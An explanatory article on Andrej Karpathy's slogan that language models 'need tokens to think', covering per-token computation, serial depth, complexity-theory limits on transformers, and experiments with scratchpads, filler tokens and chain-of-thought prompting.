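# "Models need tokens to think": Andrej Karpathy's account of fixed computation per token

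## Karpathy's claim and how a language model produces text

"Models need tokens to think" is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for a claim about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text in small pieces called tokens and do roughly the same modest amount of computation for each one. Karpathy argues that a model therefore cannot do much reasoning while producing any single token, so if a problem takes many steps, the model has to write them out and spread the work over many tokens.

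Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI. He used the phrase in *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference on 23 May 2023, and gave it a section in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a video of more than three hours for a general audience, released in February 2025. By then he had co-founded an education company, Eureka Labs, according to The Decoder's *Want to understand ChatGPT?*. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on training its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). The argument was in print by 2021, when *Show Your Work*, by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, attributed models' trouble with multi-step calculation partly to a fixed number of layers and a fixed computation time.

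### One token at a time

A token is often a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of a word according to Karpathy's slides. GPT-4, the OpenAI model he uses as an example in the video, has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and "hello world" is two tokens. The network receives each token as an identification number, without its letters, which matters for one of his examples.

The network is a transformer, a long but fixed series of arithmetic operations grouped into layers that run in order. Each layer has an attention part, where the calculation for one token uses results from the tokens before it, and a second part, called a multi-layer perceptron, that transforms the numbers further. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

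The software then picks one token. It can take the most probable one, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Karpathy compares sampling to flipping a biased coin. Raschka, in *Autoregressive text generation*, follows a single step with the prompt "Every effort moves you". If the software picks a comma, it adds the comma to the end of the text and runs the next forward pass on "Every effort moves you,". This repeats until the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. A cache stores some internal results for the earlier tokens so the software doesn't have to recompute them. It still has to finish each token before starting the next, which is why long answers take a while.

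In this loop, an ordinary transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, however hard the token is to predict. Within a forward pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. If the last layer computes that some oranges cost $4 in total, the first layer can use that result only after the model outputs "4" and receives it back as input. Writing down a step therefore lets the network run through all its layers again with the result available from the start.

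### California and Alaska

In the talk, Karpathy (2023) led up to the phrase with an example. Suppose you are writing a blog post and want to include the line "California's population is 53 times that of Alaska." First you realise that you know neither population, so you look both up (39.2 million and 0.74 million). You realise that you can't divide one by the other in your head, use a calculator to get 53, and ask yourself whether 53 is plausible. Then you try a clumsy wording, delete it and try again.

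None of this appears in the text, so a model trained on that text gets only the finished sentence. When the model produces a similar sentence, it uses about as much computation on "of" as on "53". Karpathy said the networks of the time had about 80 layers. He granted that this is not shallow, "but 80 is still not too much".

This comparison contains two complaints. The limit on computation per token comes from the network's design and would hold whatever text the model had learned from. The model also leaves out intermediate steps because the people who wrote its training text left them out, but a prompt can get it to include them.

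Karpathy told the audience that you can't give a transformer a very complicated question and expect the answer in a single token. "These transformers need tokens to think," he said. On his slides the phrase appears under the heading "Chain of thought", the field's name for intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. One way to get a chain of thought is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, which the model then imitates. Another is to add the words "let's think step by step". He explained that a model in this mode does "less computational work per token". Taken literally, this contradicts the rest of the talk, in which the work per token stays the same. The model instead has to solve a smaller share of the problem with each token.

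He also mentioned a longer instruction that had done better still in one paper, which asks the model to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". In his explanation, training text contains both good and bad solutions, a model will imitate either, and the longer wording makes it more likely to imitate the good ones. This explanation doesn't involve computation, which complicates the slogan. If accuracy goes up after "let's think step by step", the reason could be more computation or a shift towards imitating better text.

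Some of his other advice in the talk also uses extra tokens but addresses a different problem. A model can sample a bad token and cannot undo it, so he suggested generating several answers and keeping the best or the most common one. For arithmetic, he suggested giving the model a calculator and stating in the prompt that it is bad at sums.

### Emily's apples

In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy applies the same idea to writing training data. AI companies hire people to write ideal answers for a chatbot to imitate, and he asks which of two answers such a writer should supply for this problem: Emily buys 3 apples and 2 oranges. Each orange costs $2 and the total is $13. What does an apple cost? Both answers arrive at the correct $3. One gives the $3 at the start and then justifies it, while the other works towards it and gives it at the end. Karpathy thinks the answer-first version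 would be terrible to train on.

The model has to produce this answer from left to right. When the text so far is "The answer is $", the next token should be "3", but no working has been written yet. The whole calculation, (13 − 2 × 2) ÷ 3, therefore has to fit into the forward pass that produces this one token. The explanation comes afterwards, when the 3 is already part of the input, so it can't help the model find the 3. Karpathy calls the explanation "post hoc justification" and argues that training on many answers of this sort teaches a model to guess.

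The answer-last version first calculates that the oranges cost $4, then subtracts 4 from 13 to get 9, then divides 9 by 3. Each step is one small operation on numbers already in the text, and by the end the model can draw on all the earlier results. Karpathy points out that the person writing the example is guessing a little at how hard a step the model can manage in a single token.

When Karpathy gives ChatGPT the problem, it goes slowly by default, defining variables, setting up an equation and solving it. He says of the intermediate results, "These are not for you. These are for the model," and adds that the model could not reach the answer, 3, without them.

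Karpathy then tests this by telling ChatGPT to answer in a single token. It correctly returns "$3" (strictly two tokens, because the dollar sign is a separate token). He attributes this to the easy numbers, so he increases them to 23 apples and 177 oranges. ChatGPT now answers 5, which is wrong. When he lifts the restriction, it writes out the intermediate steps and gets the correct answer, 7.

This is thin evidence, and Karpathy himself calls it "a cute example". He ran each version once, and because sampling is random, a single wrong answer could be bad luck. The tests also concern only the ChatGPT of early 2025. But they do show that his statement a minute earlier was too strong, because a model can sometimes solve a problem of several steps without writing anything down. Both problems have the same three steps (multiply, subtract, divide) and differ only in the size of the numbers. So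 whether one forward pass is enough can't depend only on how many steps a person would list, since dividing by 23 may take the network much more work than dividing by 3.

Karpathy does not fully trust the written version either. Any of the intermediate steps might be wrong, as in a person's mental arithmetic, so in practice he would add "use code" to the prompt. ChatGPT then writes a short Python program, a separate program runs it, and the result (7 again) is added to the text.

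### Counting dots

He makes the same recommendation for counting. In the video he types a long row of dots and asks ChatGPT how many there are. It starts with "There are" and then has to produce the number, so all the counting has to happen in about one forward pass. It answers 161, but the correct number is 177.

Karpathy gives "the exact same reason" for this failure as for the apples, but tokenization complicates the case. The network receives the dots as a handful of tokens, one of which stands for about 20 dots. To count them, a model must have learned how many dots each token represents, and must then add up the amounts. A model that had learned the wrong amounts could write out every step of the sum and still get it wrong. Karpathy acknowledges a similar problem a few minutes later, when ChatGPT fails to pick out every third letter of "ubiquitous". He thinks the splitting of that word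 into three tokens matters more than the limit on computation.

When told to "use code", the model gets a count of 177. It only has to copy the row of dots into a line of Python, which is easy because it means repeating a few tokens, and the Python interpreter does the counting. Karpathy presents this as another instance of models needing tokens to think. It is one in that the model breaks the job into parts it can do, but most of the benefit comes from moving the work out of the model.

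In both cases a person has to anticipate the difficulty and either write the training example carefully or ask for code. By the end of the year, this was somewhat less necessary. In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy described how models trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers "learn to break down problem solving into intermediate calculations" without anyone writing the steps for them.

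### Three claims in one slogan

The argument in the video runs together three claims which need different kinds of support:

1. A model spends roughly the same amount of computation on every token.
2. That amount is small.
3. Hard problems therefore have to be written out over many tokens.

The claim that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token is about how engineers build the network, so readers can check it against the design. Karpathy says that it is "not actually fully true", because each forward pass takes more computation as the text before it gets longer, "but not by much". He still considers the fixed amount a good picture to have in mind. He made the same qualification on his 2023 slide by putting a "~" in front of "same amount of compute".

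Whether the amount of computation per token is small depends on what you count. Karpathy counts layers. There are perhaps 100 of them between the input and the next token, so one result can build on another only a limited number of times. The number of arithmetic operations is large, though. He estimates that current networks have several hundred billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), or even a trillion, and the calculation mixes the input with all of them. A hundred layers may be enough for some questions but not for others.

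People remember the conclusion about writing things out, but it doesn't follow from the other two as directly as the slogan suggests. If the computation per token has a limit, then some problems are too big for one forward pass, but this doesn't tell us which ones. The model solved the problem with Emily's 3 apples in one forward pass, but failed the version with 23 apples the one time it was tried.

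In the video, Karpathy sometimes talks of distributing computation across many tokens and sometimes of creating intermediate results, as if these were the same thing. In the good answer to Emily's problem, the tokens do both, since each additional token brings another forward pass and is also part of the solution. But a model could instead write a long row of empty tokens before its answer, which would give it the additional passes without the 4 or the 9 to work from.

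## How much computation one token gets

"Amount of computation" can mean total work or serial depth, and Karpathy's claim is more accurate for one than for the other. Total work is the number of arithmetic operations the network does for a token. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Multiplying 1,000 separate pairs of numbers takes 1,000 multiplications, but with enough calculators you could do them all at once, so the serial depth is 1. Squaring a number, then squaring the result, and so on for 1,000 steps also takes 1,000 multiplications, but extra calculators don't help because each step needs the previous result, so the serial depth is 1,000.

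### Total work

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the computation per token from the number of active parameters, meaning those the network uses for that token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so N of them require 2N operations. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which only some parameters are active for each token. Their layers contain many alternative multi-layer perceptrons, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Karpathy's remark that the calculation mixes the input with all the parameters isn't true of these models.

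Attention adds a second cost, which grows with the text. For each earlier token, in each layer, the network does a multiplication and an addition for every number it uses to score that token's relevance, and again for every number it then reads from it. In a standard design, both of these counts equal the hidden size, which is how many numbers represent a token between layers. Together:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 4 × layers × context length × hidden size

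In a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, a hidden size of 8,192 and 80 layers (the layer count Karpathy gave in 2023), the parameters account for 140 billion operations per token. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds about 2.6 billion, or less than 2%. With 100,000 tokens it adds about 262 billion, which brings the total to roughly 402 billion. Attention accounts for more operations than the parameters once the context exceeds around 53,000 tokens.

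Karpathy says the computation per token rises with length "but not by much," which is true for a short chat but not for a model working through a long document. 140 billion operations is also a lot for one token, especially one as simple as a comma.

How fast attention computation grows with context length depends on the model's design. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that frontier models use sparse attention, in which a token reads only some of the earlier ones. By contrast, attention in the open model Kimi K2.6 does roughly four times as many operations as a standard version of the same shape, in exchange for a much smaller cache, according to Epoch AI.

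Some models are designed to use more computation on some tokens than on others. In Mixture-of-Depths, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2024, a router at certain layers sends only some tokens through the layer's calculations, and the rest skip them. LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025, includes experts that return their input unchanged, so tokens routed to those experts use less computation. Both designs reduce the computation for some tokens, but neither gives a hard token more layers than the network has.

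### Where a result can go

The number of layers limits reasoning because an intermediate result can be used only in layers after the one that produced it, even when the network is processing later tokens. Suppose the question is about the capital of the country where a certain mountain lies, and layer 40 identifies the country while the network is processing the mountain's name. Layer 41 can use this result for the same token and, through the cache, for later tokens. Since attention in layer 41 reads only what layer 40 produced for earlier tokens, the country isn't available to a later token before layer 41, when only 40 layers are left to use it.

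The same restriction applies to whatever the later token adds. Each result in a chain of internal results is computed at least one layer above the one before it, even when the two belong to different tokens, so no chain in this network can be longer than 80 layers. A prompt of 10,000 tokens lets the network do much more computation in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain, and neither would a row of empty tokens.

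The sampled token, however, goes back in at layer 1, whether it is the "4" for the oranges or a written "Nepal". *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the chain of thought as the only way for a transformer to pass information from later layers to earlier ones. A hundred written tokens allow up to 8,000 layers of computation in sequence.

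This route carries little information, though. A token from GPT-4's vocabulary holds at most about 17 bits, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model represents each token internally with 8,192 numbers. If a result doesn't fit into one token, the model has to spread it over several or leave part of it in the cache, where only higher layers can read it.

### Counting the longest chain

Layers are a crude unit of sequential computation. An attention layer does more in sequence than a single matrix multiplication, and it isn't obvious whether the small rescaling steps in between should count as layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind break the computation down into elementary operations on at most two numbers. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through these operations that doesn't pass through an interpretable intermediate step. If written tokens count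 as interpretable, each one ends the path, so the opaque serial depth of a long answer is that of its deepest forward pass.

On this measure, adding up n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because you can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. A sum of 8,192 numbers takes 13 steps. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give this approximation for a standard transformer:

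opaque serial depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ hidden size + log₂ context length + 17)

Most of the steps in the bracket come from long sums. Four of these sums run over roughly as many numbers as the hidden size, and one runs over the context. The 17 is made up of 7 steps for a sum inside one attention head (a part of the attention layer that typically works with 128 numbers), 2 because the multi-layer perceptron is usually four times as wide as the hidden size, and 8 for everything else.

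For the 70-billion-parameter model with 8,192 tokens of context, this gives 80 × (52 + 13 + 17) = 6,560. At 131,072 tokens it gives 6,880.

| Context length | Operations per token | Layers | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 143 billion | 80 | 6,320 |
| 8,192 | 161 billion | 80 | 6,560 |
| 100,000 | 402 billion | 80 | 6,880 |
| 131,072 | 484 billion | 80 | 6,880 |

From the first row to the last, total work more than triples while serial depth rises by 9%, so "fixed" describes the depth well but not the work. "Small" also fits the depth better, because at 8,192 tokens the network does on average about 25 million operations for each step of its longest chain.

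The 80 layers are probably a better guide than the 6,560 steps to how many ideas can build on one another, because most of those steps are rounds of addition within one long sum. Both research groups' figures are upper bounds, since a cleverer arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps. The groups also define an elementary operation differently, so the DeepMind group's figure of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B doesn't mean that this Google model, which has fewer than half as many parameters, is deeper than the model in the table.

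Two models can do about the same total work at very different depths. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their automatic calculator to get a depth of 4,096 for a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a mixture of experts. They used a much longer context for Gemma, but this explains very little of the difference.

Depth has also grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in written text with a depth above 17,000. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Developers have lengthened chains of computation mainly by having models write more, although looped transformers or latent reasoning could change that.

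### Five cups and a thousand swaps

One way to see whether a limited depth rules out anything useful is to consider five different cups in a row. Someone swaps two of them at a time, 1,000 times, and the task is to work out their final order.

The obvious method takes 1,000 steps, one after another. A team of helpers could finish sooner by combining the swaps in pairs. Swaps 1 and 2 together amount to a single rearrangement, whatever order the cups start in, and so do swaps 3 and 4. If each helper combines one pair, the first round turns 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, the second leaves 250, and the tenth leaves one. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five cups, so a helper can look up each combination in a table with 120 rows and 120 columns. A model with a chain of thought doesn't need this method because it can write down the order of the cups after every swap, and each line is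 an easy update of the line before.

Ten rounds might well fit into 80 layers, but the theory concerns what happens as the list grows. A million swaps take 20 rounds and a billion take 30, while the network's number of layers stays the same. Computer scientists use the name TC⁰ for the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, and a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Researchers had already proved that a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰, a result that *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on. Following the cups is probably not one of these problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024)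 reports that researchers widely conjecture that combining rearrangements of five objects lies outside TC⁰. If so, no fixed stack of layers can handle lists of every length.

Writing out steps raises this limit by an amount that depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can follow the cups, or simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

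To prove that written steps are enough, they had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each written token stands for one step of the machine. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head from the tokens so far. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how this works:

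1. The transformer adds up all the earlier head movements to find where the head is now.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
3. It looks up what the machine wrote there.

Li and colleagues similarly show that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, even if the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed precision, as real chips do.

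### How far the theorems reach

The TC⁰ limit on transformers without written steps is a theorem, as is the result about P, but the claim that P is larger than TC⁰ is a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as open in August 2026. That same month, *Every Layer Counts* described the corresponding question for threshold circuits, the type that defines TC⁰, as unresolved. The conjecture about the cups must also be open, since proving it would show that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Such proofs are very hard to find. The best proven lower bound on general circuit size for any problem in P is only about 3.5 gates per input bit, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026).

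Complexity theory saw major results in 2026, but none settled whether TC⁰ equals P. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof concerns circuits that only add and multiply. These could be much weaker than ordinary circuits, so the result doesn't carry over. Also in 2026, Chukhin and colleagues report, an OpenAI algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long it takes to check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. That is a reason to be a little careful with the phrase "widely believed". Still, TC⁰ = P would be a far greater shock, because every efficient computation would then fit into a constant number of parallel steps.

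Some limits can be proved without assuming a conjecture. Li and colleagues show that a transformer that stores its numbers with fixed precision can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Following the cups is provably outside AC⁰. Theorists often let the precision grow slowly with the length of the input instead, because a fixed-precision model can't spread its attention evenly over a very long text.

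*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit that requires neither the conjecture nor fixed precision. In its task, the prompt contains a series of lookup tables, and the model has to use the result from each table to look something up in the next. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order. Because a token can read only the tokens before it, the network has to process the table for the last lookup before the earlier lookups have determined which entry it needs. For a chain of L lookups, a network with L + 1 layers can be small, but one with L layers has to grow with the length of the prompt. A single layer is enough if the model uses a chain of thought.

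This theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, the limit begins at a prompt length of about 10^(10^34) tokens. The theorem therefore can't explain why any existing model gets a sum wrong.

All of these results also concern what a network could compute with the right parameters, which may be very different from what it learns. An 80-layer network might have enough layers for the ten rounds of cup rearrangements but may never learn that method in training. The positive results have the same limitation. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network, and a model that could in principle solve every problem in P can still make mistakes in long multiplication. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results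 to trained models a central challenge for the field.

Some evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained transformers on large amounts of synthetic data for four tasks. One was modular addition (adding numbers and keeping only the remainder), which parallel circuits can do easily, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The other three (combining rearrangements, repeated squaring and working out the output of a circuit) probably need many steps in sequence. On these, transformers needed a great many layers or failed altogether without a chain of thought, but succeeded with a modest number of layers when they used one.

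Kurtulush found a similar pattern in three ordinary chatbot models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps, the models got 14% to 40% right when they had to answer directly and 74% to 94% with a chain of thought. Direct answers became less accurate as the problems required more sequential steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed about level. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, writing out the reasoning added at most about 3 percentage points. These results are consistent with serial depth limiting the direct answers. But writing out a solution also puts useful intermediate results into the text and leads the model to imitate worked solutions, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

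## Why written steps help: more computation or useful content

Since 2021, researchers have tried to find out whether written steps help because they give the model extra forward passes or because they put useful results into the text. Most experiments keep the extra tokens but change or remove their content.

### A scratchpad for 29 + 57

Nye and colleagues, who blamed fixed computation before Karpathy did, left the network alone and changed the task. They let the model write as many intermediate tokens as it needed before the answer, in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model learned to write this:

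```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

Each of the first three lines contains the digits still to be added, the digits of the answer so far and, after "C:", the carry. On the second line, the model has added 9 and 7, written 6 and carried 1. On the third, it has added 2, 5 and the carry to get 8. Each line takes at most one small sum and some copying.

After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models above a certain size could add with a scratchpad. Models trained to answer directly failed even at a billion parameters, the largest size in the experiment. Scratchpads also helped with evaluating polynomials and with predicting the output of short artificial Python programs:

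| Task | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, a few examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after training on the task | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Programs, a few examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% (more lenient scoring) |
| Programs, after training on the task | 20% | 41.5% |

Writing steps can lower a model's accuracy if it hasn't learned to write them correctly. When the model had only 374 human-written programming tasks to learn from, it got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

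Nye and colleagues gave two reasons for the gains besides longer computation. First, the text stores the carry, so the model can look it up instead of keeping it among its internal numbers. Second, writing a result down removes small errors in the internal numbers that can otherwise build up over a long calculation, because a written digit has to be one definite value, such as 6 or 7. Their experiments don't show how much each reason contributes.

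### Dots in place of reasoning

A year later, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write steps without further training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the school maths problems in GSM8K. On single-step problems, it helped very little or lowered the score.

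They also tested whether extra computation alone explained the improvement. In one version of the prompt, they replaced the reasoning with dots, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. The models did about as well as when they answered directly. In another version, the reasoning came after the answer, and this didn't help either. That prompt still contained worked reasoning, so reminding the models of relevant knowledge wasn't enough to improve their answers, and they had to write the steps first.

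The result with dots is evidence against the idea that extra tokens help whatever they contain, but not against serial depth, because a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer. It was also a weak test of extra computation. The equation for Emily's apples, (13-2*2)/3, would have given the model only ten dots, far fewer than the tokens in a written solution, and nobody had trained these models to use dots.

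In a third version, the models wrote only the equation. This helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues concluded that those questions are too hard to turn into an equation without first working through them in words.

### Getting filler tokens to work

Filler tokens are dots and other tokens with no useful content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that in 2023 these tokens did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common question sets. It also shows that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens.

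In one task, called 3SUM, the model gets a list of short strings of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. A small four-layer transformer got 100% right on lists of 12 strings when it had dots before the answer. Without dots it got 66%, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On a second task, which involved matching pairs, dots raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%.

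Dots suit 3SUM because the model can check pairs of strings in parallel. At each dot, it can add one pair and, in the next layer, check whether a third string completes the sum. At the answer token, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. This takes many tokens but very few layers.

The model didn't learn this method when trained on dots alone, and its accuracy was no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues had to mix in written solutions that went through the pairs in a fixed order. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, didn't teach the model to use dots.

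Some researchers expected filler tokens to be of little use to the language models of 2024. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported that many recent models benefit from them without special training. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 fairly easy competition maths problems and made it answer immediately, and it got 45% right. When the numbers 1 to 300 followed each problem in the prompt, it got 51%, and dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well. Changing what the prompt said about the filler made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just responding to a hint that it had extra space to think. But it solved about 91% when it could write out its reasoning, so the filler closed only about an eighth of the gap.

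Repeating the problem several times also raised the score to 51%, possibly for a different reason. The model processes the start of the first copy without access to the end, but every token in the second copy can draw on the whole problem. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which gives this explanation, compared repeated and single prompts in 70 tests on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models without reasoning. Repetition won 47 and lost none.

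Filler helps only in some cases. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on three tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. Every type of filler helped Qwen3-235B, an open model, count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. On multiplication, the types of filler that did the most harm when the prompt had no worked examples helped the most when it included them.

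Baherwani and colleagues also found a gain that can't have come from extra work on the problem. In one multiplication test, they blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, and accuracy still went up. The filler may have changed how the model spread its attention, or moved the answer to a different position. The researchers therefore don't credit the gains to extra computation alone.

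There is good evidence that models do compute over filler on other tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open models small systems of equations to solve. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%, but only when it came after the question.

To see what the models were doing, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the internal state at any layer into a token, as if that layer were the last. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number tended to appear early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. In a test on the equations, the researchers replaced the cached states at the filler positions with those from a similar problem. This changed the answer about 35% of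 the time, so the model does use what it stores there, but the answer changed to the other problem's only 6% of the time.

The order in which the values appeared is the most useful finding for Karpathy's claim. With or without filler, the intermediate values in the equations formed in the same order, with early steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. But when the model wrote the steps out, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. Filler therefore let the model spread a single forward pass over more positions but added no serial depth.

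### Which questions benefit

If extra tokens were enough, a chain of thought should help with almost any question. Kurtulush's comparison with direct answers covered five benchmarks in all. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (harder maths) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
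| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The gap between maths and knowledge questions is too wide to be chance, though the ARC results exaggerate it. The models already answered 82% to 95% of ARC questions correctly without written steps, perhaps because some were in their training data, so they had less room to improve than on MMLU. Kurtulush also cites an analysis by Sprague and colleagues that traced 95% of the gain on MMLU to questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

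Memorised answers don't explain the gains in maths. Kurtulush repeated the school maths test with new names and numbers in the problems, and a chain of thought still added 60 to 65 points.

Nobody has explained the drop in code scores. The smallest Qwen model's score fell from 74% to 46% when it had to reason first. The "direct" condition allowed 256 tokens on this task, enough to write the whole function, which is already a way of working step by step.

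The maths results have a similar weakness. Direct answers could run to 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH, so they weren't strictly limited to one forward pass. The study's measures of task depth are also rough. Kurtulush estimated the depth of a MATH problem by counting equations, and assigned each benchmark a type of computation that was supposed to indicate its depth. When another language model classified individual questions, its agreement with those types was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and Kurtulush's target was 0.7.

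### Explanations that don't need a computation limit

Written steps might help because they follow connections the model has seen in training. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections it has learned well.

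Researchers tested why written steps help by training small transformers on artificial data with 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Each training sample showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. The model was poor at predicting one variable in such a pair directly from the other, but did well if it first filled in the variables between them. Filling in the same number of irrelevant variables didn't help, so the extra tokens alone didn't explain the improvement. Steps gave no real advantage when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once.

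The same experiment supports the idea that steps make a task easier to learn. A model trained on nearly complete samples, including the pairs in question, could eventually answer directly just as well, but it needed more than three times as much training.

So a wrong direct answer doesn't prove that the network has too few layers, because it may never have learned the connection. Missing connections could also partly explain why longer problems are harder to answer directly, since any particular long combination is rare in training text. But they can't explain why Li and colleagues' shallow transformers failed at serial tasks despite plenty of training on direct answers.

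Karpathy himself suggested another explanation in 2023, that a prompt for step-by-step reasoning makes the model imitate better text. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), which tested prompts containing worked examples with nonsensical reasoning. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35, and its solution begins by subtracting 32 from 42. An OpenAI model of the time solved 15.4% of GSM8K problems when answering directly, 48.5% with sound examples and 39.5% with nonsensical ones, so the nonsensical examples produced nearly three quarters of the gain. But when the model got a problem right, the steps it wrote itself were almost always sound. The examples had mostly shown it what kind of text to write, which doesn't explain why writing such text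 leads to better answers.

Steps can also help a model find a fact it already has. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) looked at questions that need a single fact and no multi-step reasoning. When reasoning models missed a fact stored in their parameters, thinking before answering recovered it 40% to 65% of the time. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was at most 20%. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found evidence that thinking helps both because the extra tokens give the model room for hidden computation and because writing down related facts helps it recall the right one.

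This seems to conflict with the small gains on Kurtulush's knowledge questions. One likely reason is that those questions were multiple-choice, so the right answer was already in the prompt and the model only had to recognise it. Retrieval is also a poor explanation for the gains in maths, because a model can't recall the answer to a problem whose numbers are new.

### Steps that don't match the problem

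The result hardest to reconcile with the view that the content of written steps matters comes from an experiment with mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Some learned from solutions alone. Others also learned to write out a search first, listing the squares that a standard algorithm would explore. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the searches so that each maze was paired with the search for a different maze.

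On mazes like those in training, models trained only on solutions got 10.0% right, those trained with correct searches got 79.9%, and those trained with shuffled searches got 83.3%. In one test on an unfamiliar type of maze, the models trained with shuffled searches got 95.4% right, against 62.1% for those trained with correct ones. The models trained with shuffled searches never wrote a search that was valid for the maze they were solving.

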